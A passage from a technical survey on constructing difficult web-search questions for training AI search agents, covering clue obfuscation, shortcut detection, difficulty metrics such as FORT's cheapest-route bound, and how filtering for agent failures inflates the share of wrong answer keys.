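
$$E = N \times f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k$$

and the probability that there are none is about $e^{-E}$.

In an example with invented numbers, there are 200,000 other novels and five clues that each fit 1 in 20 of them. A novel passes all five with probability 1 in 3.2 million, so $E = 0.0625$ and the answer has about a 94% chance of being unique. If rewriting loosens one clue so that it fits 1 in 4, $E$ rises to 0.3125 and the chance drops to about 73%. Loosening a second clue by the same amount raises $E$ to 1.5625 and lowers the chance to about 21%, so after two rewrites of one clue each, the question probably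 has more than one answer.

Deleting a clue can be worse than loosening it. If the builder drops one of the original five, $E$ rises from 0.0625 to 1.25 and the probability falls to about 29%. Deletion is safest when the remaining clues still identify the answer easily, and Liu and colleagues' prompt directs it at questions with several routes to the answer. A builder can also offset vagueness by adding clues. A new clue that fits 1 novel in 5 exactly cancels the effect of loosening another from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4.

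Multiplying the fractions is correct only if the clues are independent, and facts about real things often aren't. Suppose one clue is that the novel has a Portuguese translation and another is that it has a film adaptation. Popular novels are more likely to have both. If half of the novels that match the first four clues also match the fifth, instead of 1 in 20, then $E$ is 0.625 and the chance of a unique answer is about 54%, even though each clue alone is as selective as before. Facts that rarely occur together have the opposite effect. Few bishops have been boxing champions, so a question with both clues has fewer false matches than the formula predicts.

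Some candidates also resemble the answer more closely than others. If Ines Varga had written a sequel to *The Salt Ledger*, it would certainly match the clue about her training and would probably have the same translator. Only the clues about the publication date and the film might rule it out. The calculation treats that sequel like any of the other 200,000 novels, but a builder should worry about it more than about all the rest.

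This calculation can't be exact for a real question because no one can count the candidates on the open web. Deng and colleagues have a model judge whether each fact is too distinctive. For Marie Curie, the model would choose "worked at a university in France" over "won Nobel Prizes in two different scientific fields". This is a sensible way to avoid a clue that gives away the answer, but it doesn't show how many people fit all the facts together.

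### When obfuscation goes too far

The first sign that a question has been obfuscated too much is often that no agent solves it. Deng and colleagues describe a question about a politician who died 61 years after the year of his birth. It said that his party had its headquarters in "a certain European capital", that another party dated from "a certain year", and that he had been a minister in "a region". These descriptions were so broad that they also fitted an unrelated person. The repaired question refers to the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe, the mid-20th century, and a federated state. The capital could still be Berlin or Vienna, so the agent still has something to work out.

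Repairs like this often fail. After one round, the agent found the correct answer to 40% of the draft questions it had previously failed to solve. The other 60% may include some excellent hard questions, but the agent would also fail on questions with no findable answer. Pang and colleagues label a question hard when the agent fails, but they also have it checked for a unique, findable answer.

Other over-obfuscated questions have several valid answers. Before filtering, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model with browsing tools, answered 47.3% of WebSailor's questions correctly, compared with 90.2% of those in WebDancer, an older training set. Li and colleagues checked questions by hand and attributed the low accuracy partly to real difficulty and partly to vague conditions that allowed more than one answer. They claim that the stored answer always satisfies the clues, but the Paris street in their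 example suggests otherwise. An agent that finds a different valid answer gets no reward, so training discourages a successful search.

Some questions work, but no person would ask them. One of Deng and colleagues' questions asks for the director of a film whose running time, in minutes, is a three-digit number whose digits sum to 10. Their agent found the answer too easily, so a repair changed the condition to digits that sum to a multiple of five. For films between 100 and 199 minutes long, this raises the number of possible running times from 10 to 20. The same question includes the clue that the film's composer plays "a certain instrument typically belonging to the keyboard family". The closest everyday equivalent is trying to identify a half-remembered film, but people do that from a scene or an actor they remember rather than from the sum of the digits in its running time.

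Liu and colleagues acknowledge that questions as hard as BrowseComp's are rare in typical use. They justify such questions as a way to train agents that search better than people do. Real requests are often vague too, but for different reasons. *SearchArt* describes requests that leave their purpose implicit and scatter the relevant constraints through the message, so the agent has to decide what evidence it needs before it can answer. A question about whether to replace two monitors with one, for example, can be vague without containing a disguised name that the agent has to identify.

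Lin and colleagues try to catch these problems with a checklist. After each round of obfuscation, the model checks whether the replacements are accurate and sound natural, whether any revealing names remain, whether a model could still answer from memory, and whether the answer is still unique. It must complete at least five rounds. A single round is unlikely to satisfy all four checks, since replacing one more name may make the wording less natural or admit a second answer. The same model does the rewording and the reviewing, so it may miss its own mistakes. The team checks the answers again in a separate stage.

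### The skills that obfuscation leaves out

In *WebSailor-V2*, Li and colleagues object to relying on obfuscation as the main source of difficulty. They agree that it exercises useful skills: working out what a vague description refers to, forming guesses and testing them by searching, and combining evidence from several sources. But they regard these as only some of the skills a highly capable web agent needs, and argue that training on a narrow range of uncertainty leaves a model poorly prepared for the ambiguity of real research.

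Their remedy is "a wider array of defined uncertainties", but they don't list these uncertainties when they explain how they write questions. They do describe using the denser graphs with cycles and placing answers at different positions in a graph. These create uncertainty about where to start and which unknown to settle first, even if every fact in the question is exact, as in the earlier question about the novel whose author taught at the film director's school.

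The team's results don't clearly show whether this wider range of uncertainty makes better agents. With the same limit on how much text the model could process at once, the new agent, though built on a smaller model, scored about 16% on BrowseComp, against 12% for the largest agent in the first version. But the smaller model was also newer, and the team had changed the tools and the training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

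In tasks built with obfuscated clues or tangled graphs, every clue is still true and an answer always exists. An agent trained on these tasks can learn to keep searching until it finds an answer that fits every clue. That habit may be a problem when a person's request rests on a mistake, because the agent should then point out the mistake and stop searching.

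## Why a complicated question can still have an easy route

A builder can count the entities in an evidence graph, the links between them and the steps from the first clue to the answer. Those numbers describe the route the builder had in mind, which the agent isn't given and doesn't have to follow. If one search happens to bring up the answer, the rest of the graph doesn't make the question any harder.

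*SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific search tasks, reports no correlation between the number of retrieval steps designed into a question and how hard agents find it. *MMSearch-OPD* (2026), which builds tasks from text and images, scores difficulty by adding up the pieces of evidence required at each step of the intended chain. The paper notes that this total does not measure the shortest possible route or a model's chance of success.

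Deng and colleagues designed their pipeline, FORT, to address this problem. They define a question's difficulty by its easiest route, then try to make that route longer.

### The cheapest route

An agent may not need all the clues. Suppose only one novel fits the last two clues in the first question about *The Salt Ledger*: a translator who later headed a town's government, and a film with an island as its only location. An agent that has confirmed both can stop, because the other two clues can't change the answer.

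The last two clues are then an identifying subset. In the notation introduced earlier, a subset $P$ of a question's clues is identifying when $\mathrm{Ans}(P) = \{y^*\}$, meaning that only the answer key satisfies every clue in $P$. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the collection of all identifying subsets and $\Sigma$ the search tools available to the agent. $Q_\Sigma(P)$ is the smallest number of retrieval calls that can confirm that $y^*$ satisfies every clue in $P$. Each call may use only names and values that appear in the question or in what the agent has already retrieved, so a route can't begin with a search for "Ines Varga".

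The cheapest route has length

$$Q^*_\Sigma = \min_{P \in \mathcal{I}} Q_\Sigma(P)$$

Now let $D_{\text{post}}(q)$ be the lowest average number of calls with which any agent could answer question $q$ if it had no prior knowledge of the subject and never guessed. Deng and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\text{post}}(q) \geq Q^*_\Sigma$$

An agent that never guesses can't stop until it has confirmed some identifying subset. Its calls up to that point form a valid route, so it must make at least as many calls as the shortest valid route.

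Suppose confirming all four clues about the novel takes at least six calls, but confirming the last two takes only four. Then $Q^*_\Sigma$ is at most 4, however many steps the builder planned. If a search using words from the question finds a page about the film that mentions both the island and the translator's later career, $Q^*_\Sigma$ is 1.

Adding a clue to a question that already has a unique answer therefore cannot raise $Q^*_\Sigma$. Every subset of clues that identified the answer still does, the new clue may create more such subsets, and its wording may give the agent something new to search for. To lengthen the shortest route, a builder has to replace or weaken the clues that make it short.

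The inequality gives only a lower bound on the number of calls. If $Q^*_\Sigma$ is 20, an agent without prior knowledge needs at least 20 calls. If $Q^*_\Sigma$ is 1, the agent may still need 100, because it has to think of the right search. But an agent that tries a question many times in training has many chances to find a short route if one exists.

The length of a route through a given subset has its own lower bound:

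$$Q_\Sigma(P) \geq \max\big(M_{\text{ev}}(P),\ \mathrm{dep}(P)\big)$$

$M_{\text{ev}}(P)$ is the number of separate retrievals needed to collect evidence for every clue in $P$ if the agent could search for anything. Ten facts on ten different pages need ten retrievals if each retrieval returns one page. $\mathrm{dep}(P)$ is the length of the longest chain of calls in which each call depends on something an earlier one revealed, when the agent searches in the way that keeps this longest chain as short as possible. $s(P) = |\mathrm{Ans}(P)|$ is the number of candidates that still fit, so it determines which subsets are identifying.

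Real agents do have prior knowledge. For a particular agent $\pi$, the framework writes the actual cost as

$$\Omega(q, \pi) = D_{\text{post}}(q) - U_\pi(q)$$

where $U_\pi(q)$ is the number of calls that memory and other advantages save. This is mostly bookkeeping, since nobody can measure $U_\pi(q)$ separately. For an agent that searches badly it would even be negative. But the equation does separate routes that are open to everyone from those that exist only because one model already knows something.

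### Four kinds of shortcut

**One page covers several clues.** Suppose a question describes a novelist who was born in a port, trained as a pharmacist and taught at a film school. All three facts come from Varga's obituary, so a search that repeats them might find it at once. Deng and colleagues found a real case in open training data, where a question asked for a holding company in the Pacific whose origins lay with a hospitality entrepreneur in Apia in the early 1900s. The agent's first search mostly paraphrased the question, and one snippet in the results named Grey Investment Group and confirmed several of the clues.

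The builder can fix this by taking the facts from different pages. For example, the builder could keep the pharmacist clue and replace the other two with the translator's term as mayor, from a town's records, and the film's location, from an archive. FORT draws on Wikidata, the open web, structured databases, Google Scholar and Google Maps. It also creates derived facts, which are unlikely to appear in full on any one page. A question might include the age difference between Varga and the film's director, which an agent can work out only after finding both birth years. Other derived facts include a venue where two performers both once played, or the number of prizewinners in a cast.

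**One clue is enough by itself.** Suppose the builder adds that the novel's first edition was printed on paper made from seaweed. Only *The Salt Ledger* fits, so an agent can search for seaweed paper and ignore the rest of the question. In one real question, the agent had to find the year in which four things happened, including the first regular color broadcast by a US television network. It searched for the broadcast, got 1951, and used the other clues only to check that answer. The clue about an international convention on displaced persons would probably have worked too, since the convention's common name, the 1951 Refugee Convention, includes the year.

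A better clue is that the first edition had fewer than 200 pages, which is true of many novels. However, the builder may need several such clues to keep the answer unique.

**The question contains a searchable name or phrase.** A builder wants the agent to identify a film, then its director, then the school she founded, and finally a novelist who taught there. But the question includes the school's name, the Orsk Film School, so the agent looks up who taught there and skips the first three steps.

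A builder who removes the school's name needs another way to describe it, and a cycle in the graph helps. In the earlier ring question, the school is "a film school founded by the director of the novel's film", which identifies it by its relations without naming anything. This is why FORT starts from a cycle whenever it can.

A single phrase can make a carefully obfuscated question easy to answer. One question about a Canadian union leader identified a city by the meaning of its name and the union by other organizations with the same initials. But it also said that the leader had told people the province wanted to "work, not protest". By its second round, the agent was searching for the union's initials, the city and that phrase together, and Jack Munro's name appeared in the results.

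**The model may already know the answer.** Suppose a question asks for an 1890s novel whose author managed a London theatre, and whose unauthorized German film version a court ordered destroyed. The question contains no names, but a model will probably recognize *Dracula* before searching. Making the clues vaguer won't help much if the model still recognizes the story, so the builder has to choose a less famous novel. FORT prefers seeds without an English Wikipedia page, then runs a quick search to make sure enough evidence exists elsewhere.

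In a question from existing data, the clues led from a coastal town to a Roman conqueror, a civil war, a naval battle and the death of a queen. The agent named Cleopatra before using any tool, and the first search result that mentioned her came from a query that already contained her name.

### When the answer first appears

Nobody can compute $Q^*_\Sigma$ for a question on the open web, because that would require listing every candidate and every possible search. Deng and colleagues instead run a strong search agent and take three measurements from its successful attempts. $\widehat\Omega$ is the average number of retrieval calls. The second measurement is the round in which the answer first appears:

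$$T_{\text{hit}} = \min(T_{\text{tool}}, T_{\text{model}})$$

where $T_{\text{tool}}$ is the first round in which a retrieved text contains the answer and $T_{\text{model}}$ the first in which the agent writes it. The third is the share of attempts with $T_{\text{model}} < T_{\text{tool}}$, meaning that the agent names the answer before it has seen any evidence for it.

The team drew 200 questions from each of several training sets and gave them all to the same agent with the same search budget. DeepDive, DeepResearch-9K and REDSearcher are open training sets, like InfoSeek and OpenSeeker.

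| Training set | Round of first appearance | Retrieval calls | Named before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch-9K | 3.4 | 47.8 | 27.2% |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.0% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% |
| DeepDive | 15.5 | 47.7 | 7.4% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% |
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 11.0% |

DeepDive and DeepResearch-9K questions take about the same number of calls, but the answer appears in round 15.5 on average in DeepDive and round 3.4 in DeepResearch-9K. OpenSeeker's questions take almost 85 calls, yet the answer appears after about nine, and in nearly a third of successful attempts the agent names it before seeing any evidence. An agent trained on these trajectories sees many searches, but most of them come after the answer has appeared.

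Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, give independent reasons to distrust the number of calls, since a long trajectory can simply mean that the agent is lost. They ran six agents on 830 BrowseComp questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in which people had marked the relevant ones. Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches, together with the page visits that followed them, added no new evidence. Failed attempts were about two to three times as long as successful ones. The most accurate agent made a median of 14 searches per question and got 74.1% right, while the least accurate made a median of 33 and got 38.0% right.

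More searching does help systems that hardly search. In *SciExplore*, systems that searched more were more accurate, but the less accurate systems included one that made fewer than two searches per question.

The round in which the answer first appears doesn't always show when the agent found it. An answer such as "1951" can appear on an irrelevant page, and an agent can read the right name without recognizing it. This may happen often with FORT's questions, where the agent made about 94 more calls after the answer first appeared, compared with about 75 for OpenSeeker, although FORT's 94 are a smaller share of its total. The agent probably didn't spend all 94 calls checking the answer, since GLM-4.5 needed only 18 to check a proposed BrowseComp answer in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

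An analysis of 200 successful FORT attempts supports this. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, match each clue to the searches and evidence that addressed it. The number of distinct sources was 90.2% of the number of clues, so few pages covered more than one clue. But in attempts of about 140 calls, the chain of dependent searches that took the most calls before the answer appeared averaged only 5.9. Most of the effort evidently went into other work, such as trying and discarding candidates. For 40.2% of the clues, the evidence the agent found left only one or two plausible answers, so even FORT has many clues that narrow the answer sharply once an agent manages to look them up.

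All these figures depend on the agent and search engine as well as the questions. A newer model may have memorized an answer that this one had to search for, and another search engine may rank the revealing page first. The third measurement also misses answers that the model has memorized but doesn't write down until a search confirms them.

### Removing the controls

To see what the controls do, the team removed them one after another from a set of 2,000 questions and ran the same agent each time. Each row in this table also lacks the controls removed in the rows above it.

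| Control removed | Accuracy | Retrieval calls | Round of first appearance | Named before evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 141.9 | 46.5 | 11.4% |
| Cycles | 36.5% | 124.8 | 42.7 | 12.6% |
| Long-tail entities | 42.7% | 101.2 | 39.6 | 15.0% |
| Derived facts | 53.2% | 87.7 | 38.3 | 16.3% |
| Varied sources | 57.4% | 74.3 | 36.8 | 17.7% |
| Generic facts | 65.0% | 69.5 | 35.3 | 20.3% |
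| Obfuscation | 81.6% | 43.7 | 11.8 | 22.3% |

Every removal made the questions easier on all four measures. The first five removals together halved the number of calls but made the answer appear only about 11 rounds earlier. Removing obfuscation then made it appear another 23.5 rounds earlier. So the other controls seem to lengthen the search as a whole, while obfuscation does the most to delay the answer.

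The order in which the team removed the controls matters, though. When they removed obfuscation, the questions were already about well-known entities and contained distinctive facts from few sources. An exact name or date is especially revealing in such a question. If the team had removed obfuscation first, its effect might have been smaller, and another control might have had the largest effect.

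The averages also include only successful attempts, so each row covers different questions. The first row covers the 29% of questions the agent could solve, presumably the easier ones, while the last covers more than 80%. The real difference in difficulty is therefore probably larger than the table shows, unless many of the unsolved questions in the first row are broken.

### Repairing a question after an agent has tried it

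No builder can foresee every page that a search engine might return. After FORT has written a draft, a strong agent attempts it, and the draft passes only if the agent

- answers correctly
- uses at least a set number of retrieval turns
- doesn't come across the answer too early
- doesn't name the answer before finding evidence for it.

If the agent reaches the answer too quickly, the pipeline finds the earliest clue that gave it a shortcut and repairs it. The pipeline may hide a name, replace a distinctive fact or use evidence from another page. If the agent knew the answer from memory, the pipeline strengthens the evidence path or starts again from a different entity.

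The question about the film whose running time had digits summing to 10 went through this process. Another clue described an aviation incident in the year of the film's release, in which the Soviet Union shot down a target that had come from a place with four runways. Those two details identified the incident and therefore the year, and the running time then left only one film. The two clues together gave an easy route to the film and its director, although neither clue named them. The repaired question refers only to "a certain country during the Cold War" and "a certain international airport", and it loosens the condition on the running time.

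On drafts with shortcuts, refinement raised the average number of calls from 33.9 to 82.7 and moved the first appearance of the answer from round 12.4 to round 31.4. The share of attempts in which the agent named the answer before seeing evidence fell from 17% to 12%. Some of the increase in search length would probably have occurred without any repair, because the team selected these drafts for having a quick attempt, and a second attempt at the same question would tend to be slower. The answer still appears a little over a third of the way through the trajectory, so refinement lengthened the search both before and after that point.

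### Testing for failure is not enough

An easier way to look for good questions is to keep those that agents get wrong. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Dr. Free* that this can fail badly. They examined Dr. Zero, a method in which one model writes questions, another tries to answer them, and the writer is rewarded more for difficult questions. With one base model, the writer produced about 20,000 questions labelled as needing two or more steps, without searching for 99.995% of them. In 96.4% of cases, the answer was already in the passage the writer had started from. A stronger base model did better, but the answer was still in the starting passage 83.9% of the time.

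The team then took 100 supposedly multi-step questions from each of three methods and had a judge model try them with limited information. The judge could answer 81% of Dr. Zero's questions from the starting passage alone, and 88% from some single passage. Giving the question writer a ready-made chain of facts from a knowledge graph, while still rewarding difficulty, cut the share answerable from the starting passage to 20%. But the judge could now answer 48% from memory, perhaps because the small model that set the difficulty reward didn't know things that the judge did.

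Qian and colleagues replace the difficulty reward with a direct comparison between the full evidence and the shortcuts:

$$\text{gain} = L(c_{\text{full}}) - \max_{b \in B} L(b)$$

Here $L(c)$ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed model assigns to the answer key, given the question and the text $c$. The full evidence is $c_{\text{full}}$, and the set $B$ contains the shortcuts: no text at all, the starting passage, the results of one search, and each passage in the chain alone. The writer earns this part of its reward only if the full evidence makes the answer more likely than any shortcut does. Like the framework behind FORT, this test scores a question by its weakest point. It also avoids running an agent several times on every question, which made training the writer more than seven times faster.

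With this reward, each of the four shortcuts worked on at most 5% of the questions. That is a large improvement, although the audit tested the same kinds of shortcut that the reward penalizes. A question with three necessary passages could still have a shortcut through two of them, since $B$ doesn't include pairs. The questions are also short chains over Wikipedia, much simpler than the tasks FORT builds.

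*SearchArt* targets the same shortcuts in two stages. When building a question, it hides names and numbers, in addition to the controls on seeds and sources described earlier. A model then extends the chain of reasoning with more facts from the same part of the graph, and the pipeline keeps the longer version only if its answer is still unique and every added step is relevant. However, the extra steps help little if the original shortcut still works.

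The finished questions then go through three tests. A baseline model tries each one several times without tools, and if it answers correctly even once, the team rejects the question or lowers its priority. The same model tries again with search, and the team favors questions it solves in no more than half its attempts. A stronger agent must then solve the question at least once.

The first test catches some of what FORT's diagnostics miss, because a search can't mask prior knowledge when the model has no tools. But it measures only the baseline model's knowledge, and the stronger agent that supplies training trajectories may have more. The other two tests count correct answers without recording when the answer first appeared. If an agent solves a question in two of eight attempts, the question gets the same score whether each success took one lucky search or a hundred calls. When several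 attempts succeed, a judge model also favors the concise ones with little irrelevant exploration. This is a sensible way to teach efficient searching, but if one of those attempts found a shortcut, the judge will probably keep that one.

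## Checking that the stored answer is right and the task is solvable

Working backwards from an answer ensures that it fits the facts collected along the way, but those facts may be false, the question may misstate them, or another answer may fit just as well. Most teams therefore check their finished questions. Some checks are for errors and others are for difficulty, and filtering for difficulty can increase the share of wrong answer keys in a dataset.

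### How an answer key fails

The failure builders discuss most is a question with a second valid answer. *Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this problem to obfuscation, which agrees with the earlier calculation of how quickly false matches multiply as clues get vaguer.

The builder's source can also be wrong. Suppose a web page treats two men called Rui Teles, a translator and a mayor, as one person. Then the clue that the translator of *The Salt Ledger* headed a town's government is false. An agent that looks up the mayor properly will reject *The Salt Ledger*, and probably every other novel too.

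Some facts are true when the builder collects them and false a year later. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark written by people, accepts only answers that don't change over time. Clues can also go out of date. *REDSearcher* (2026), which describes one of the open training sets compared earlier, replaces some names with descriptions that an agent needs a special tool to resolve, such as a city about two hours' drive west of another place, or a scholar with roughly a given number of citations. The drive will take about as long next year, but citation counts keep rising, so the scholar's description may later fit someone else.

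The model that writes the question may misread a relation and, for example, call a teacher at the Orsk Film School its founder. The program can also make the larger mistake of pairing a question with the wrong entity from its graph, which may be why Li and colleagues stored a Paris street as the name of a piece of music.

Finally, the evidence for an answer may be unavailable. BrowseComp stores questions and answers but not the supporting pages, which Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to recover in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave o3 all 1,266 questions and answers and had it search for evidence for each clue. It produced nothing usable for 124 of them. For another 137, the team couldn't download at least one of the pages it cited, partly because o3 had made up some of the addresses. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 and confirmed 830. The other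 answers aren't necessarily wrong. In most of the cases the students rejected, they couldn't find enough evidence with a reasonable effort.

Sometimes a page contains the evidence for an answer, but an agent can't read it. *FineVerify* (2026), which presents a method for checking an answer one clue at a time, gives the example of a country that ranked in the OECD's top ten for mammography machines per person in 2023. The stored answer, Finland, is right, but the 2023 figures appear only after a reader clicks something on the page, and clicking doesn't change the page's address. The checker therefore reported that it had found no evidence.

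### From the saved sources to a strong agent

The simplest check is to give a model the question, the answer key and the evidence saved during construction. *REDSearcher* discards a task if the model finds a clear contradiction. *Synthesizing Agentic Data for Web Agents with Progressive Difficulty Enhancement Mechanisms* (Pandit, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and requires the sources to fully support both the question and the answer, which a model votes on several times. Either version should catch the Paris street, but it can't catch a false statement in the source itself or a second answer that is missing from the saved pages.

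Next, a model tries to answer without any tools, to identify questions it can answer from memory. *REDSearcher* removes the task if the model succeeds, while *SearchArt*, as described earlier, gives the model several attempts and favours tasks it never gets right. But a match with the stored answer is also some evidence that the stored answer is right, so this check tends to remove tasks whose answers are correct. If 10% of the stored answers are wrong and the model knows the answers to a fifth of the other questions, the share of wrong stored answers among the remaining tasks rises to about 12%. Later checks can raise it much more.

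*REDSearcher* submits the whole question to a search engine and discards the task unless the answer appears in the snippets of the first 50 results. This check shows that the answer is on the searchable web, but it also discards any sound question whose answer turns up only after several different searches, which is the kind these builders usually want. Other teams do nearly the opposite. For *BrowseComp-ZH*, a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) had their writers revise any question whose answer appeared on the first page of Baidu, Bing or Google.

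The same writers tried each question on two weaker systems, GPT-4o and DeepSeek with web search, and made it harder if both found the answer easily. But a weak agent's failure doesn't show whether a question is hard or broken.

A strong agent's success is better evidence about a task than its failure. The builder started from the answer and wrote clues for it, so if an agent working from those clues reaches the same answer, the answer is probably right and the task solvable. *REDSearcher* runs one strong agent several times and keeps a task if at least one attempt reaches the answer key. Pang and colleagues also require the successful attempt to give a clear solution with sources.

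Even if an agent reaches the stored answer, the answer or the clues may be wrong. Pandit and colleagues give a question about a company "headquartered in Sherburn-in-Elmet", in Yorkshire, that makes the foam inserts for a brand of guitar bag. Their agent reached the stored answer, Zotefoams, after 93 tool calls. But Zotefoams has its headquarters in Croydon, in south London, so either the clue or the answer is false. An agent that accepts the best available candidate can match the stored answer despite such an error whenever most of the clues point to a well-known name.

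### Looking for a second answer

Zhu and colleagues use three models to search deliberately for rival answers, which none of the checks above does. The first model writes two or three vague clues. The second, the attacker, searches for a different answer that also fits all the clues. If it finds one, the third model adds a clue to exclude it, and the attacker tries again.

For *The Salt Ledger*, the opening clues might be that the book dates from between the wars and that its author trained in a health profession. The attacker finds a nurse's novel from 1928 that also fits, so the third model adds a clue about the translator who became mayor. The loop stops when the attacker finds no other book that fits and the question has the minimum number of clues, or after ten rounds.

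Zhu and colleagues note that each new clue removes at least some of the rival answers, so their number keeps falling. It may not reach zero, because the loop also stops if the attacker overlooks the last rival, and an obscure one is the easiest to overlook. Each added clue may also give the agent a new shortcut. Pang and colleagues use a similar search for rivals, but they can also respond by restoring a clue that an earlier step had pruned or by rewriting the question.

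A method that needs less computation uses answers that agents have already given and that disagree with the stored answer. In Pandit and colleagues' pipeline, a model reads what the agent's tools returned and votes on whether those results reasonably support the agent's answer. If they do, the team discards the question. This check adds almost no computation, but it tests only the one alternative answer that the agent proposed.

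For BrowseComp-ZH, Zhou and colleagues had ten contributors, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, write 480 questions. The team removed 76 because another contributor found the answer within ten minutes using an ordinary search engine. Several AI systems, including OpenAI's Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then tried the other 404. When a system's answer differed from the stored one, annotators checked whether it also met all the question's conditions. They found such an answer for 115 questions (28%), and removing these left 289 in the final benchmark.

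The question writers were careful and combined several conditions to make each answer unique, but 24% of the original 480 questions had a second answer, even if none of the 76 easy ones did. The share may be higher, because the annotators could consider only the alternative answers that some system had proposed. In the English translation of one surviving question, a television drama's leading man performed at China's Spring Festival Gala "six years later", with no indication of when the six years began.

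### What happens when builders keep the failures

A builder who wants hard tasks may keep only those that an agent can't solve, but this is risky. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tasks have wrong answer keys, and an agent solves sound tasks 60% of the time. The builder keeps the tasks that the agent misses in four independent attempts.

The agent misses a sound task four times in a row with probability $0.4^4$, or 2.56%, so about 230 of the 9,000 sound tasks remain. All 1,000 broken tasks also remain, provided the agent never happens to give the wrong stored answer. About 81% of the remaining tasks then have wrong stored answers, up from 10%.

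In general, if a share $w$ of the keys is wrong and the agent solves sound tasks with probability $p$, the share of wrong keys after $k$ failed attempts is

$$\frac{w}{w + (1-w)(1-p)^k}$$

The builder can add a checker afterwards. The last column of this table assumes a checker that removes nine out of ten wrong answer keys and never discards a sound task.

| Failed attempts required | Wrong keys among tasks kept | After the checker |
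|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 3% |
| 2 | 41% | 6% |
| 4 | 81% | 30% |
| 8 | 99% | 94% |

After four attempts, about 30% of the remaining keys are wrong even with this good checker. To get back to the original 10%, it would have to remove 97.4% of the wrong keys that reach it. A builder who makes the difficulty test stricter therefore also needs a better checker.

The calculation treats all sound tasks as equally hard, which usually makes the result look worse than it is. Suppose the agent solves half of the sound tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The average is still 60%, but the agent now fails all four attempts on about 12% of the sound tasks. Among all tasks with four failures, the share with wrong keys is 48% before the checker and about 8% after it. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how many sound tasks are nearly impossible for the agent, and a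 builder can't learn that number from failures alone.

### Three ways to use an agent's attempts

Pandit and colleagues' pipeline makes questions harder until the agent fails. In one version, a program collects facts in a tree and a model writes a question and answer from one branch. If the agent solves it, the model gets another branch and writes a harder question. In the other version, the answer stays fixed. The program picks the least popular of several candidate entities, based on signals such as search trends, and a model keeps obscuring the question until the agent gets it wrong.

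In a loop like this, unlike in a single test, every rewrite is another chance to break the question, and a broken question ends the loop because the agent can't match the key. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each rewrite has a 5% chance of breaking the question and the agent solves 80% of the sound versions. About 21% of the questions that come out of the loop would then be broken, so the source check and the check for rival answers are especially important here.

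The pipeline produced about 12,000 questions. The team then ran them again with an agent based on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which reached the stored answer on about 5,500. Those questions are probably mostly sound. The other 6,500 could be wrong or too hard for that agent, and the team left them out of the fine-tuning data.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a filter that also keeps questions that agents fail, but checks them much more thoroughly. Several agents with different prompts and model versions answer each question. Another agent with search tools then checks the answer key and all the proposed answers in several passes. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the key is correct and every proposed answer is verifiably wrong.

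The second condition removes a task if any agent's answer is valid. The task is too easy if the agent found the stored answer, and ambiguous if it found a different valid one. Using varied agents helps because they are more likely to propose different alternatives to the stored answer.

But none of these agents solved the tasks that pass, so the selection effect applies in full and the checking agent is the only safeguard against it. If that agent accepts a wrong key because it appears on a plausible page, no successful attempt exists to contradict it. DeepSeek was more cautious with its general tasks, such as trip planning, and kept only those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

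*SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires at least one successful attempt for search tasks too. Its question writer starts with a random Wikipedia passage and a target of three to seven searches, then searches for related material and writes a question and answer. A search agent attempts the question four times. *SAGE* counts the pair as correct if any attempt matches the answer, and as hard enough if every successful attempt took at least the target number of searches.

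If the pair fails either test, the writer receives the records of its own work and the agent's, and tries again. In one case, the writer first asked for the date of a publisher's early book sale that led to a national book fair in Bangladesh. The agent needed too few searches, so the writer replaced the publisher's name with a description of its founder and kept the same answer, February 21, 1972.

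Only 18% of first drafts passed both tests, but 50% passed after three rounds of feedback. When the writer produced new drafts without seeing the agent's record, 47% passed after three rounds, so most of the gain evidently came from having more tries.

Requiring at least one success reverses the selection effect. In the example with 10,000 tasks, suppose that when a key is wrong, the agent's answer matches it in 2% of attempts. If the builder keeps only tasks where at least one of four attempts matches the key, fewer than 1% of the kept tasks have wrong keys. The real figure could be higher for SAGE, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the questions and tried to answer them, and it may misread a page the same way twice. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring one match can still let in false content.

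The price is that builders lose good questions. The agent never matched the answer on 29% of SAGE's first drafts, and the team had Gemini sort these failures by cause:

- The agent's searches didn't retrieve what it needed (54%).
- The agent made some other error (20%).
- The question writer made an error (19%).
- The question was ambiguous (7%).

By this count, about three quarters of the rejected drafts were sound. Faulty drafts make up roughly 7.5% of all first drafts, close to the 10% in the invented example, but only 26% of the failures, compared with 81% in the example. This seems to be because some sound questions are much harder than others. The agent succeeded in 87% of attempts on the drafts it solved at least once. If every sound draft had been that easy, the agent would almost never have failed one four times. These percentages are rough because they rest on one model's judgement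 of its own work, but they suggest that the calculation with unequal difficulty is closer to reality.

### Repair and what the audits found

Instead of discarding unsolved drafts, Deng and colleagues give each one a single round of the repair described earlier, which rescues 40% of them.

The team then had three people with research training check 150 FORT questions, 50 from each of three groups. For repaired questions, they also saw the earlier draft but didn't know which version was which.

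| Group | Version | Answer correct | Answer unique | Wording unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once | Final | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Repaired to remove a shortcut | Before | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| | After | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Repaired because the agent failed | Before | 88% | 72% | 74% |
| | After | 94% | 90% | 88% |

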